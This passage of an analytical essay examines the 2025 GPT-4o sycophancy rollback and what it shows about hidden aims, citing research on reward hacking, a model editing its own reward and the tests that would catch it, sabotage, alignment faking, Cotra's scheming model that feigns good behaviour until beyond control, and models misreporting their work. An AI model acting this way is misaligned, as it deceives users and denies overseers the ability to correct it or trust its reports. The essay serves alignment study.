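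This is good evidence that changing a model's tone can also change the substance of its answers. It is not evidence of approval-seeking, because the warm models learned by imitation and nobody rated their replies during training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warmth often comes with a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns one may also learn the other. HH could have become less truthful in the same way, even if the thumbs signal had rewarded only friendliness.

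The experiment included no programming tasks or requests for harsh criticism. It also used a simpler method than OpenAI's, with no competing reward for accuracy. A reward of that kind might have prevented some of the errors.

### Sycophancy as a direction in the model

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes a way to measure such changes in a model's internal activations. A program takes a description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The trait's persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of instructions. The researchers built vectors for sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to invent facts in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

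The researchers then fine-tuned the models on different collections of text. Some were written to demonstrate one of the traits, while others merely contained errors, such as mistakes in mathematics. Models that moved further along a trait's vector during training showed more of that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Flawed training text could increase sycophancy even when nobody intended it to.

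Movement along one trait's vector also correlated with the other traits, at between 0.34 and 0.86. This partly supports the worry that training for one fault brings others with it, though the correlations here may come from the training text rather than from any link between the traits.

OpenAI could make the same measurement on HH and GG to see whether the April training moved the model along anything besides sycophancy, but it has published no such comparison. A shift along a sycophancy vector would not settle which reading is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* explains that a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so it can control behaviour even when it combines several mechanisms.

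### From flattery to cheating

Approval-seeking would be more worrying if a model that had learned to flatter went on to cheat in ways nobody had taught it. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this with a series of tasks, each rewarding a more serious kind of gaming. The model first learned to echo users' political views and to flatter, and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the final task, which was not part of its training, it had the chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward.

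The model edited its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the first model not to be sycophantic made the edits rarer but did not eliminate them.

The result shows that such generalization can happen, though it was very rare. It is weaker evidence of what training on flattery alone would do, because the model had also been rewarded for falsifying the checklist. The researchers had designed every stage to reward gaming, whereas OpenAI's training included rewards for correct and safe answers.

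*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* describes a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, again mixing sycophancy with other kinds of gaming. After training on four sets of tasks that rewarded gaming, one of which involved sycophancy, the model gamed a different group of tasks 2.6 times as often as before. Discussing the post, one of the researchers wrote that they were "very uncertain" how important the effect would be in practice. They had tried to repeat the work on GPT-4 but completed only one small experiment, whose results looked similar.

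In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,073 short dialogues, filtered to remove lies and dangerous advice. In each, the assistant does a poor job but satisfies the user's stated measure of success, for instance by packing in polite phrases. The models went on to game new tasks, and in some cases they also behaved badly in unrelated ways. This training, too, worked by imitation, so it did not test what models would learn from a reward.

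### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, used a setup closer to commercial practice. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or in specially written training documents, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training where those methods could work.

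The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour. When asked to help with code for the research project itself, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour like this. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Testers who only talked to such a model could easily conclude that the problem had gone.

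The remedy was to describe cheating as acceptable in the instructions during training. The model still learned to cheat but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. The other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the cheating counted as wrongdoing, and not only on whether it was rewarded.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose only in training runs where the model learned to hack. Prompts that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour kept misalignment low. Teaching the model the same idea through synthetic documents did not, even though the model professed the belief when questioned.

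Flattery is hard to place on this account. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids it, so a model trained on the Spec might treat it as a violation. But flattery is also common in polite conversation, and a model could learn to flatter more without learning to break rules. No published experiment has trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone and then looked for sabotage.

The clearest sign of something like approval-seeking comes from training on tasks, not from chat. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes how researchers ran reinforcement learning on 80 tasks they knew could be gamed. The resulting model misbehaved far outside those tasks. Its written reasoning was often about how it was being graded, and the researchers flagged one such pattern, "grader sycophancy", in 27% of episodes. They concluded that the model was motivated to get a high reward.

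That closely matches the approval-seeking reading, with a grader in place of the user. But *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that the result does not establish what causes the faults that arise in ordinary post-training on demonstrations and preferences. OpenAI has not said how much of the April training involved tasks a model could game.

### Over-optimization or a change of persona

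Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure the April episode was. Some think OpenAI simply optimized too hard for a flawed measure of what users want. Others think training shifted the model towards a different persona, a consistent character it had learned to imitate from human writing, and that flattery was one of that character's traits.

The best argument for over-optimization is that a reward based on thumbs ratings could produce the flattery by itself. Shapira and colleagues analysed how training amplifies agreement without having to assume any change of character. HH did what its reward probably favoured, but reward cannot explain emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code then recommends that AI enslave humanity. An ordinary reward model would give that recommendation a low score.

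The best argument for the persona view is the breadth of HH's behaviour. The same adoring manner appeared in business advice, estimates of IQ and replies to people who had stopped taking medication. Ratings from everyday chats would contain few conversations about stopping medication, so something more general must have carried the behaviour over. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the rollback as an example of the safety problems that persona training can cause, and their own experiment produced false agreement without rewarding approval.

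Sycophancy across many topics does not by itself show that training changed the model's persona. A reward model that scores agreement highly in general may also score agreement about medication highly, and training would then reward that behaviour directly. The persona explanation is needed only if the model changes in ways that training did not reward.

The two views are also partly compatible, since the model may have learned a persona from over-optimized training. Some people therefore reject the distinction. They see both as training that generalized in ways nobody predicted, and they doubt that naming the type of failure will help anyone foresee the next one.

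*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) goes further than either side, proposing that sycophancy and the harmful actions of AI agents are two strategies of a single system, the first for normal conditions and the second for when the model faces a threat to its existence. Consistency training has opposite effects on sycophancy and reward hacking, which makes a simple version of this idea less likely, but this finding does not test behaviour under threat.

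Over-optimization is the best-supported explanation of the April failure, because it follows from what OpenAI said about its rewards and requires no hidden change. A shift of persona could plausibly explain how the flattery spread, but the evidence for it comes from other models. Approval-seeking in the full sense has the least support, since HH kept flattering people who found it annoying.

OpenAI could test these judgements if it still has HH, GG and the reward models from April. The test would need prompts on which the April rewards favoured the plain, honest answer, including programming tasks with hidden faults. If HH did worse than GG on those prompts too, over-optimization of the known rewards would not be enough to explain the difference.

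## What open flattery does and does not show about latent goals

HH flattered users openly, and OpenAI began replacing it four days after the rollout started. This can look like evidence that HH probably had no hidden goal that OpenAI would reject. A model with such a goal can keep it only while its developer sees no reason to retrain or replace it, so it should avoid attention. HH drew attention by telling users that their joke business plans were genius.

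Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that AI could cause human extinction. Yet *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the website If Anyone Builds It, concedes that language models do not appear to be strategic about feeding people's delusions. For example, when ChatGPT has drawn a hedge fund manager into a delusion, it does not try to get the manager to pay vulnerable people to talk to ChatGPT.

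GPT-4o's open flattery is weak evidence against a hidden aim, because flattery probably earned good scores in training. Training pushes a model away from replies that score badly, so a model protecting an aim would need to score well. If raters liked praise, such a model would praise them, just as a model without a hidden aim would.

To hold back its flattery, GPT-4o would also have needed to predict that the public would mock a manner that raters and users in A/B tests had liked. OpenAI had the test results and knew its own testers had misgivings, and it still launched the update. GPT-4o had learned from a vast amount of text, but nothing suggests it could predict how the public would receive its next version.

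The model would also have needed a goal that being withdrawn would interfere with. If a model's only goal is to win this user's approval in this conversation, being replaced next week makes no difference. A model has a reason to avoid conspicuous behavior now only if its goal extends beyond the conversation and depends on this particular version surviving.

The rollback would not have removed any aim that GPT-4o had already acquired by March. OpenAI went back to GG, the March version, and so discarded only what the April training had changed.

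### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In a 2021 guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra explained why good behaviour in training is such weak evidence of a model's aims. She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adviser and cannot see résumés or check references. There are three kinds of applicant.

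- Saints want to manage the estate well and look after the child's long-term interests.
- Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or satisfies the letter of the instructions, regardless of what happens later.
- Schemers have their own plans for the money and power, and want the job in order to carry them out.

If the child asked the applicants to explain their strategies and chose the most convincing, a Sycophant with a terrible plan could win, because an eight-year-old can't tell which strategy is best. A Schemer would say whatever got the job. If the child instead demonstrated how to make decisions and hired the adult who imitated the child most closely, a Sycophant who really decided everything like an eight-year-old would ruin the company, and a Schemer could keep up the imitation until they signed the contract. A long trial period would not help either, since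 Sycophants and Schemers both have good reason to perform well during it.

The child stands for a developer, and hiring stands for training, which searches possible models for one that performs well. Training selects models by their outward behaviour, just as the child selects candidates by theirs.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries mentioned an unnamed researcher who had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. The researcher is almost certainly Cotra, because the article describes the danger as systems that "single-mindedly pursue human approval", which is nearly word for word how she defines a Sycophant.

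A chatbot that gushes over every poem is sycophantic in the ordinary sense, but it is a Sycophant in Cotra's sense only if it is pursuing approval. A Sycophant need not flatter anyone. One of her examples is a financial adviser that gets approval for making its customers money and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look good for as long as anyone checks them. Another is a model that gets approval for developing vaccines quickly, and covertly releases pathogens it already understands so that it can do so.

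Her Schemer develops in three stages, which she illustrates with a model that designs drugs. Early in training, a better grasp of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to want that understanding rather than to please people. Later it learns enough about the world to work out that it is being trained, and that its trainers want it to care about designing drugs. It then realizes that they would change its motivation if they noticed it, so it acts as a Saint would, even passing up chances to learn more science, until it is out of training and beyond anyone's control.

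Cotra's three types can be compared with a habit of flattery, which involves no aim at all.

| | Rewards favour honest answers | Rewards favour flattery | Nobody can correct the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | Honest | Honest, until training changes it | Honest |
| Sycophant | Honest | Flatters | Still seeks approval |
| Schemer | Honest | Flatters | Pursues its own aim |
| Habit of flattery | Honest, once training has removed the habit | Flatters | Flatters |

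When the reward favours honest answers, as in the first column, every type of model gives them, so the developer learns that the reward works but not which type it has. In April the rewards probably favoured flattery, at least for many prompts. That is the case in the second column, which is hardly more informative. Open flattery counts against a Saint, but it does not distinguish a Sycophant from a Schemer, or either of them from a model with a mere habit of flattering. The better sign of a habit is still that HH complimented people who found it annoying.

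Cotra also reports that optimists about alignment often find her three characters too human, and expect that advanced models will have no long-term goals and will be more like tools or act largely out of habit. Pessimists reply that training will favour long-term goals because pursuing them is a simple way to do well on many complex tasks. HH is a poor test of this disagreement, since chat replies seldom require a long-term plan.

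### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the open flattery should change anyone's mind. Write "aim" for the possibility that HH had a hidden aim:

$$\frac{P(\text{aim}\mid\text{flattery})}{P(\text{no aim}\mid\text{flattery})}=\frac{P(\text{aim})}{P(\text{no aim})}\times\frac{P(\text{flattery}\mid\text{aim})}{P(\text{flattery}\mid\text{no aim})}$$

The left side is the odds of a hidden aim after seeing the flattery. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often a model with a hidden aim would flatter divided by how often a model without one would.

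Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden aim. Out of 1,000 models trained as HH was, they would expect 100 to have a hidden aim and 900 not to. If 80% of each group flatter people openly, 80 flatterers have a hidden aim and 720 do not, so the chance that a flatterer has one is still 10%. If models with a hidden aim are only half as likely as the others to flatter, 40 of the 760 flatterers have one, and the chance falls to about 5%.

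The difference between the two cases is that none of the models in the first would hold back their flattery to protect an aim, while half of those in the second would.

| Hidden-aim models that would hold back | Chance of a hidden aim, given open flattery |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

A model with a hidden aim would hold back from open flattery only if it could foresee the correction, the correction would damage that aim, and it could avoid flattery even though training rewarded it. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, one in eight such models would hold back. Seeing open flattery would then lower the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 8.9%.

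Even that looks generous for GPT-4o. A model that avoids flattery while training rewards it loses reward, and training then shifts it towards flattery anyway. To avoid flattering users after release, it would have to flatter during training and then stop, which requires telling training and release apart. HH didn't stop on release, so it was not doing this, but there is little reason to think that GPT-4o could have done it. The figure should stay close to its starting value.

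Applying the rule again for every screenshot would be a mistake, because the replies all came from the same model after the same training. Once it is clear that HH flattered people, another example adds almost no evidence about why. Treating three flattering replies as independent, each half as likely from a model with a hidden aim as from one without, would wrongly cut the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 1.4%.

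What flattery shows also depends on what counts as a hidden aim, because it can be evidence for one aim and against another. Suppose that 50 of the same 1,000 models seek approval, 50 conceal some unrelated aim, and 900 have neither aim. Suppose also that 80% of the approval-seekers flatter people openly, compared with 20% of the models with an unrelated aim and 40% of the rest. Of the 410 models that flatter, 40 seek approval and 10 have the unrelated aim. The chance that a flatterer has one of these aims is therefore about 12%, up from 10%, but the chance that it has the unrelated aim falls from 5% to 2.4%.

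HH also flattered people who found the flattery annoying, which is evidence against approval-seeking. If approval-seeking models are half as likely as other models to do that, the chance that HH was seeking approval drops back to about 5%, where it started.

None of this helps to choose the starting figure, and people disagree sharply about it. One argument for a high figure is that there are more possible Schemers than possible models that aren't scheming, because a Schemer could have many different goals, whereas a model that isn't scheming must have harmless ones. The blog AI Optimists calls this the counting argument, attributes it to a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, and tries to debunk it.

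Counting the possible goals gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one, and there is little reason to believe that. Cotra herself gives an example in which training strongly favours one possibility. People shown several red objects of the same shape, all labelled with a made-up name, expect the name to refer to the shape, but researchers have found that neural networks usually go by the colour. Nobody could have predicted this by counting the possible rules. Since training can favour a rule that people would not expect, we also cannot simply assume that it favours harmless goals.

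### OpenAI asked for honesty and got flattery

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Adler later wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the model had been "disobeying OpenAI's goals", and that he had begun to fear that preventing misbehaviour might be far harder than the world can manage today.

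The strongest form of his argument is that OpenAI was unusually well placed to succeed. It had skilled staff and full control of the training, and what it wanted was fairly simple. It had also written this down, including a section against sycophancy. If a developer in that position gets the opposite of what it asked for, we have little reason to trust that developers can choose the aims of more powerful models.

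The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes that ChatGPT will readily agree that one should not encourage psychosis and can explain how to avoid it, yet in long conversations it tells people who are losing touch with reality that they are brilliant. The supplement attributes this to a gap between knowing what is good and being moved to do it, and concludes more generally that "you don't get what you train for".

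The April update is an odd example of that lesson because, in one important respect, OpenAI got what it trained for. It added a reward for pleasing users, and the model pleased users in the A/B test. If flattering replies earned a higher total reward, then the training reinforced flattery, whatever OpenAI had written in the Model Spec.

An opposing aim isn't needed to explain why ChatGPT could recite the rules against flattery and still flatter users. A model learns what people consider right from its training text, but it learns how to reply to them partly from rewards, so it can learn a rule without learning to follow it.

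### A wrong reward and a divergent aim

Adler's phrase "different goals" could refer to either of two faults. The developer may unintentionally reward behaviour it does not want, which the model then learns to produce. Or the model may acquire an aim that differs from the reward but happened to lead to high scores in training. Cotra's drug-designing model, for example, acquired scientific curiosity in this way.

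| | Wrong reward | Divergent aim |
|---|---|---|
| What scored well in training | Something the developer did not want | Possibly exactly what the developer wanted |
| What the model learned | To produce whatever scored well | An aim that led to good scores at the time |
| Where the fault appears | Wherever the reward and the developer's wishes conflict, often in training | Mainly in situations unlike training |
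| What a better reward does | Improves the behaviour | May improve the behaviour and leave the aim in place |

Suppose the woman with two months' savings asks HH about her candle business and it calls her plan visionary. If raters like that sort of answer, the wrong reward fully explains it. A divergent aim would be a better explanation if HH talked her into quitting even though raters, the Spec and every other source of reward favoured caution. Nobody has shown that HH did this, but outsiders can't rule it out because OpenAI has not published its rewards.

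A wrong reward could also produce a divergent aim. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that a model rewarded enough for flattery may develop "a generalized drive" to flatter, which would be extremely difficult to root out. Such a drive might persist after the developer removed the thumbs signal. The experiments on whether flattery spreads into other misconduct suggest that this is possible, but they do not show that it happened in April.

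OpenAI's later progress in reducing sycophancy is consistent with the view that the model had been trained on the wrong reward. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the GPT-5 announcement, in which OpenAI said it had added conversations that would normally lead to over-agreement and taught the model not to agree. Sycophancy scores fell after this change.

One would also expect this from a model that had only become more careful. Cotra writes that when people discover bad behaviour and mark it down, a Sycophant might become a Saint or might "just learn to cover their tracks better", and that if the model is good at it, nobody may be able to tell which has happened. Adler has the same worry, that a model might learn to flatter only when the flattery isn't obvious.

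If Anyone Builds It treats the months of continuing flattery after April as evidence that companies cannot control their models' drives. But it also predicts that companies will eventually suppress most of the visible symptoms without fixing the root cause. If both persistent flattery and its disappearance fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it. Better evidence would have to be behaviour that a wrong reward does not explain.

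What the episode shows about control in general depends on how careful OpenAI was, which outsiders do not know, as John Pressman points out in a the passage Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution and still released HH, then aligning a model is hard, but if it was careless, the episode is mainly evidence about OpenAI. A good deal of evidence suggests carelessness, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its own Spec described the fault, and it launched the model despite its testers' doubts.

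The April update supports part of Adler's argument. He told Goldman that the root of the issue was how hard it is "to align a model to the precise values you want", which is a more modest claim than his remark about the model's goals. OpenAI chose its own rewards and did not foresee what they would produce together. A developer that cannot predict what behaviour its rewards will produce has limited control over that behaviour, even if training optimises for the rewards perfectly.

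One practical conclusion in the supplement also holds without any claim about aims. In its example, a man named John agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful but keeps doing it to his friends. Nobody should give John a great deal of power, whatever his reasons and however kind he is to everyone else. The same applies to a model, whether its behaviour comes from a habit or a hidden aim.

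### The episode as a product error

Many people described the incident in software terms. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second post to a good service outage report, but for "an AI personality bug". OpenAI's first post discussed the model's default personality, and Georgetown Law quoted Joanne Jang as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Lambert called the cause "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error".

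One could then argue that the episode has no bearing on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. On this view, it was a bad update, like one that makes a search engine rank the wrong pages first. OpenAI changed a setting, disliked the result, restored the old version and promised better tests. It found an ordinary cause, and explaining the failure required no theory of models' goals.

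None of the people quoted above takes that last step. Lambert was answering the accusation that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, so he was contrasting a "simple" error with malice. In the same article, he says the trouble goes far beyond training methods and calls tuning models to people's preferences one of the "unsolvable problems facing chatbots".

The simplest objection is that HH broke the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Adler described the Spec to Goldman as the core of OpenAI's approach to alignment. A model that does what the Spec forbids is misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the cause. OpenAI used similar language in its first post, which listed steps to "realign the model's behavior". In its second post, OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review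 of the safety risks it already tracked.

The flattery also differs from a software bug in how it can be fixed. A programmer who finds a faulty line can correct it and usually show that the fault is gone. OpenAI could restore the old model within a day, but it had no faulty line to correct and could only estimate which of its changes had produced the flattery. It had to change the training and then measure whether the next model flattered people less.

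Some people use "alignment" more narrowly, for the danger that a capable model will pursue its own aims against its developers' wishes. In that sense, the product-error view is mostly right about HH, because nobody has found evidence of such an aim. The episode still has some bearing on the danger because it is evidence of how companies behave, whatever was happening inside GPT-4o. Cotra thought that rewarding a model for approval might produce Sycophants, and in 2025 a leading company added such a reward to the training of a model with hundreds of millions of users, without testing for the obvious side effect.

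### Looking for an aim that researchers planted

Better evidence about latent goals would have to come from a behavior that is much more or much less common in models with a hidden aim than in models without one. To measure that difference, researchers need to know which models have the aim, and one way to know is to give it to some models deliberately.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to please reward models, the scorers used in training, and not to admit it. They then had auditors search for the aim. This comes closer to the question that HH left open than any collection of screenshots does, because the aim was a form of approval-seeking that the researchers had deliberately separated from what the model would say about itself.

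Much of what a reward model scores highly is simply good service, such as a clear explanation or working code. A model that aims to get high scores from reward models would therefore give many of the same answers as one that aims to help. Asking the model about its aims would not settle which one it has either. If it had been successfully trained not to admit the aim, it would deny having it, as would a model without that aim.

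An auditor would learn more from cases where reward models are known to be wrong. Meta's heart model, for example, scored goodbyes highly. A chatbot with a habit of saying goodbye might do so everywhere. But if it said goodbye only when it had reason to think a heart model was scoring it, and stopped when told that a different scorer was in use, that would suggest it was aiming at the score. Auditors could also search the training data for material that might have taught it to do this, or examine the model's internal activity.

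Planting aims in models lets researchers measure how good such a test is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning sign appears in 60% of models with a planted aim and 5% of models without one. If someone starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden aim, seeing the sign raises that probability to 57%, and not seeing it lowers it to 4.5%. Open flattery, by comparison, changed the probability by about one percentage point or not at all.

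These rates might not hold for an aim that arose by accident. Researchers who plant an aim usually know clearly what it is and train for it directly, so it may be more uniform and easier to recognize than one that arises from ordinary post-training. An auditor in such an experiment also knows to look for a hidden aim. In April 2025 nobody at OpenAI had reported a reason to suspect one in HH.

### Why GPT-4o is a poor guide to the models of 2026

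Any judgement about whether GPT-4o was hiding something depends heavily on its capabilities. It probably could not predict how the public would react to it or reliably tell when it was in training. A more capable model might do both, and the same behaviour would then need to be interpreted differently.

Open flattery would be stronger evidence against a hidden aim in such a model, as the row for 90% in the table shows. More often, though, a model shows nothing alarming, and then greater ability makes the evidence weaker. Suppose that 90% of models without a hidden aim pass every behavioural test. If clumsy models with a hidden aim pass only 40% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 4.7%. If skilful ones pass the same tests 85% of the time, it falls only to 9.5%.

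The rewards have also changed. Since 2025 OpenAI has trained its models against sycophancy, so a newer model that doesn't flatter people is doing what its rewards favour. As the table shows, all of Cotra's types would behave the same way in this case, so the lack of flattery doesn't show which type the model is.

Newer models also spend much more of their time on long tasks, where the equivalent of flattery is a convincing report of success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively describes the faults of recent models as "apparent-success-seeking". On this account, a model tries to appear to have performed well across many kinds of work, sometimes at the expense of its other objectives. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported what it had done, a fault that fits this description.

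That sounds like the approval-seeking that HH did not clearly show. But Redwood Research thinks that much, perhaps most, of the behaviour comes from an untidy mixture of motivations that worked well in training, and does not see coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage in it. If this is right, the latest models can mislead their users more seriously than HH did without being driven by one hidden aim. Redwood's description is an informed guess, and a model with one well-concealed aim might look much the same.

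Readers of the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagree about how far to trust the way AI systems appear to behave. One writes that current systems do not scheme against their training or oversight, do not strategically cover up mistakes, and will generally admit them when asked. Another replies that the systems may simply be unable to subvert their training, and that the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already contradicts the claim about covering up mistakes.

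A model that is unwilling to scheme and one that is unable to scheme look alike until the model becomes more capable. If GPT-4o doesn't scheme because it can't, then no number of reassuring results from it would be evidence about a successor that can. Mowshowitz made a cruder version of this point within days of the rollback. In remarks quoted in Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), he argued that an AI that tries to fool people isn't so bad while it does it badly, but "we will not stay so fortunate in the future".

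He assumed that HH was trying to fool people, which the evidence does not establish. His warning about later models does not depend on that assumption, because it concerns what a more skilful model could do. But the warning is not evidence that any later model has a hidden aim. A developer would have to check each new model for one, using tests that still work when the model can tell it is being tested.
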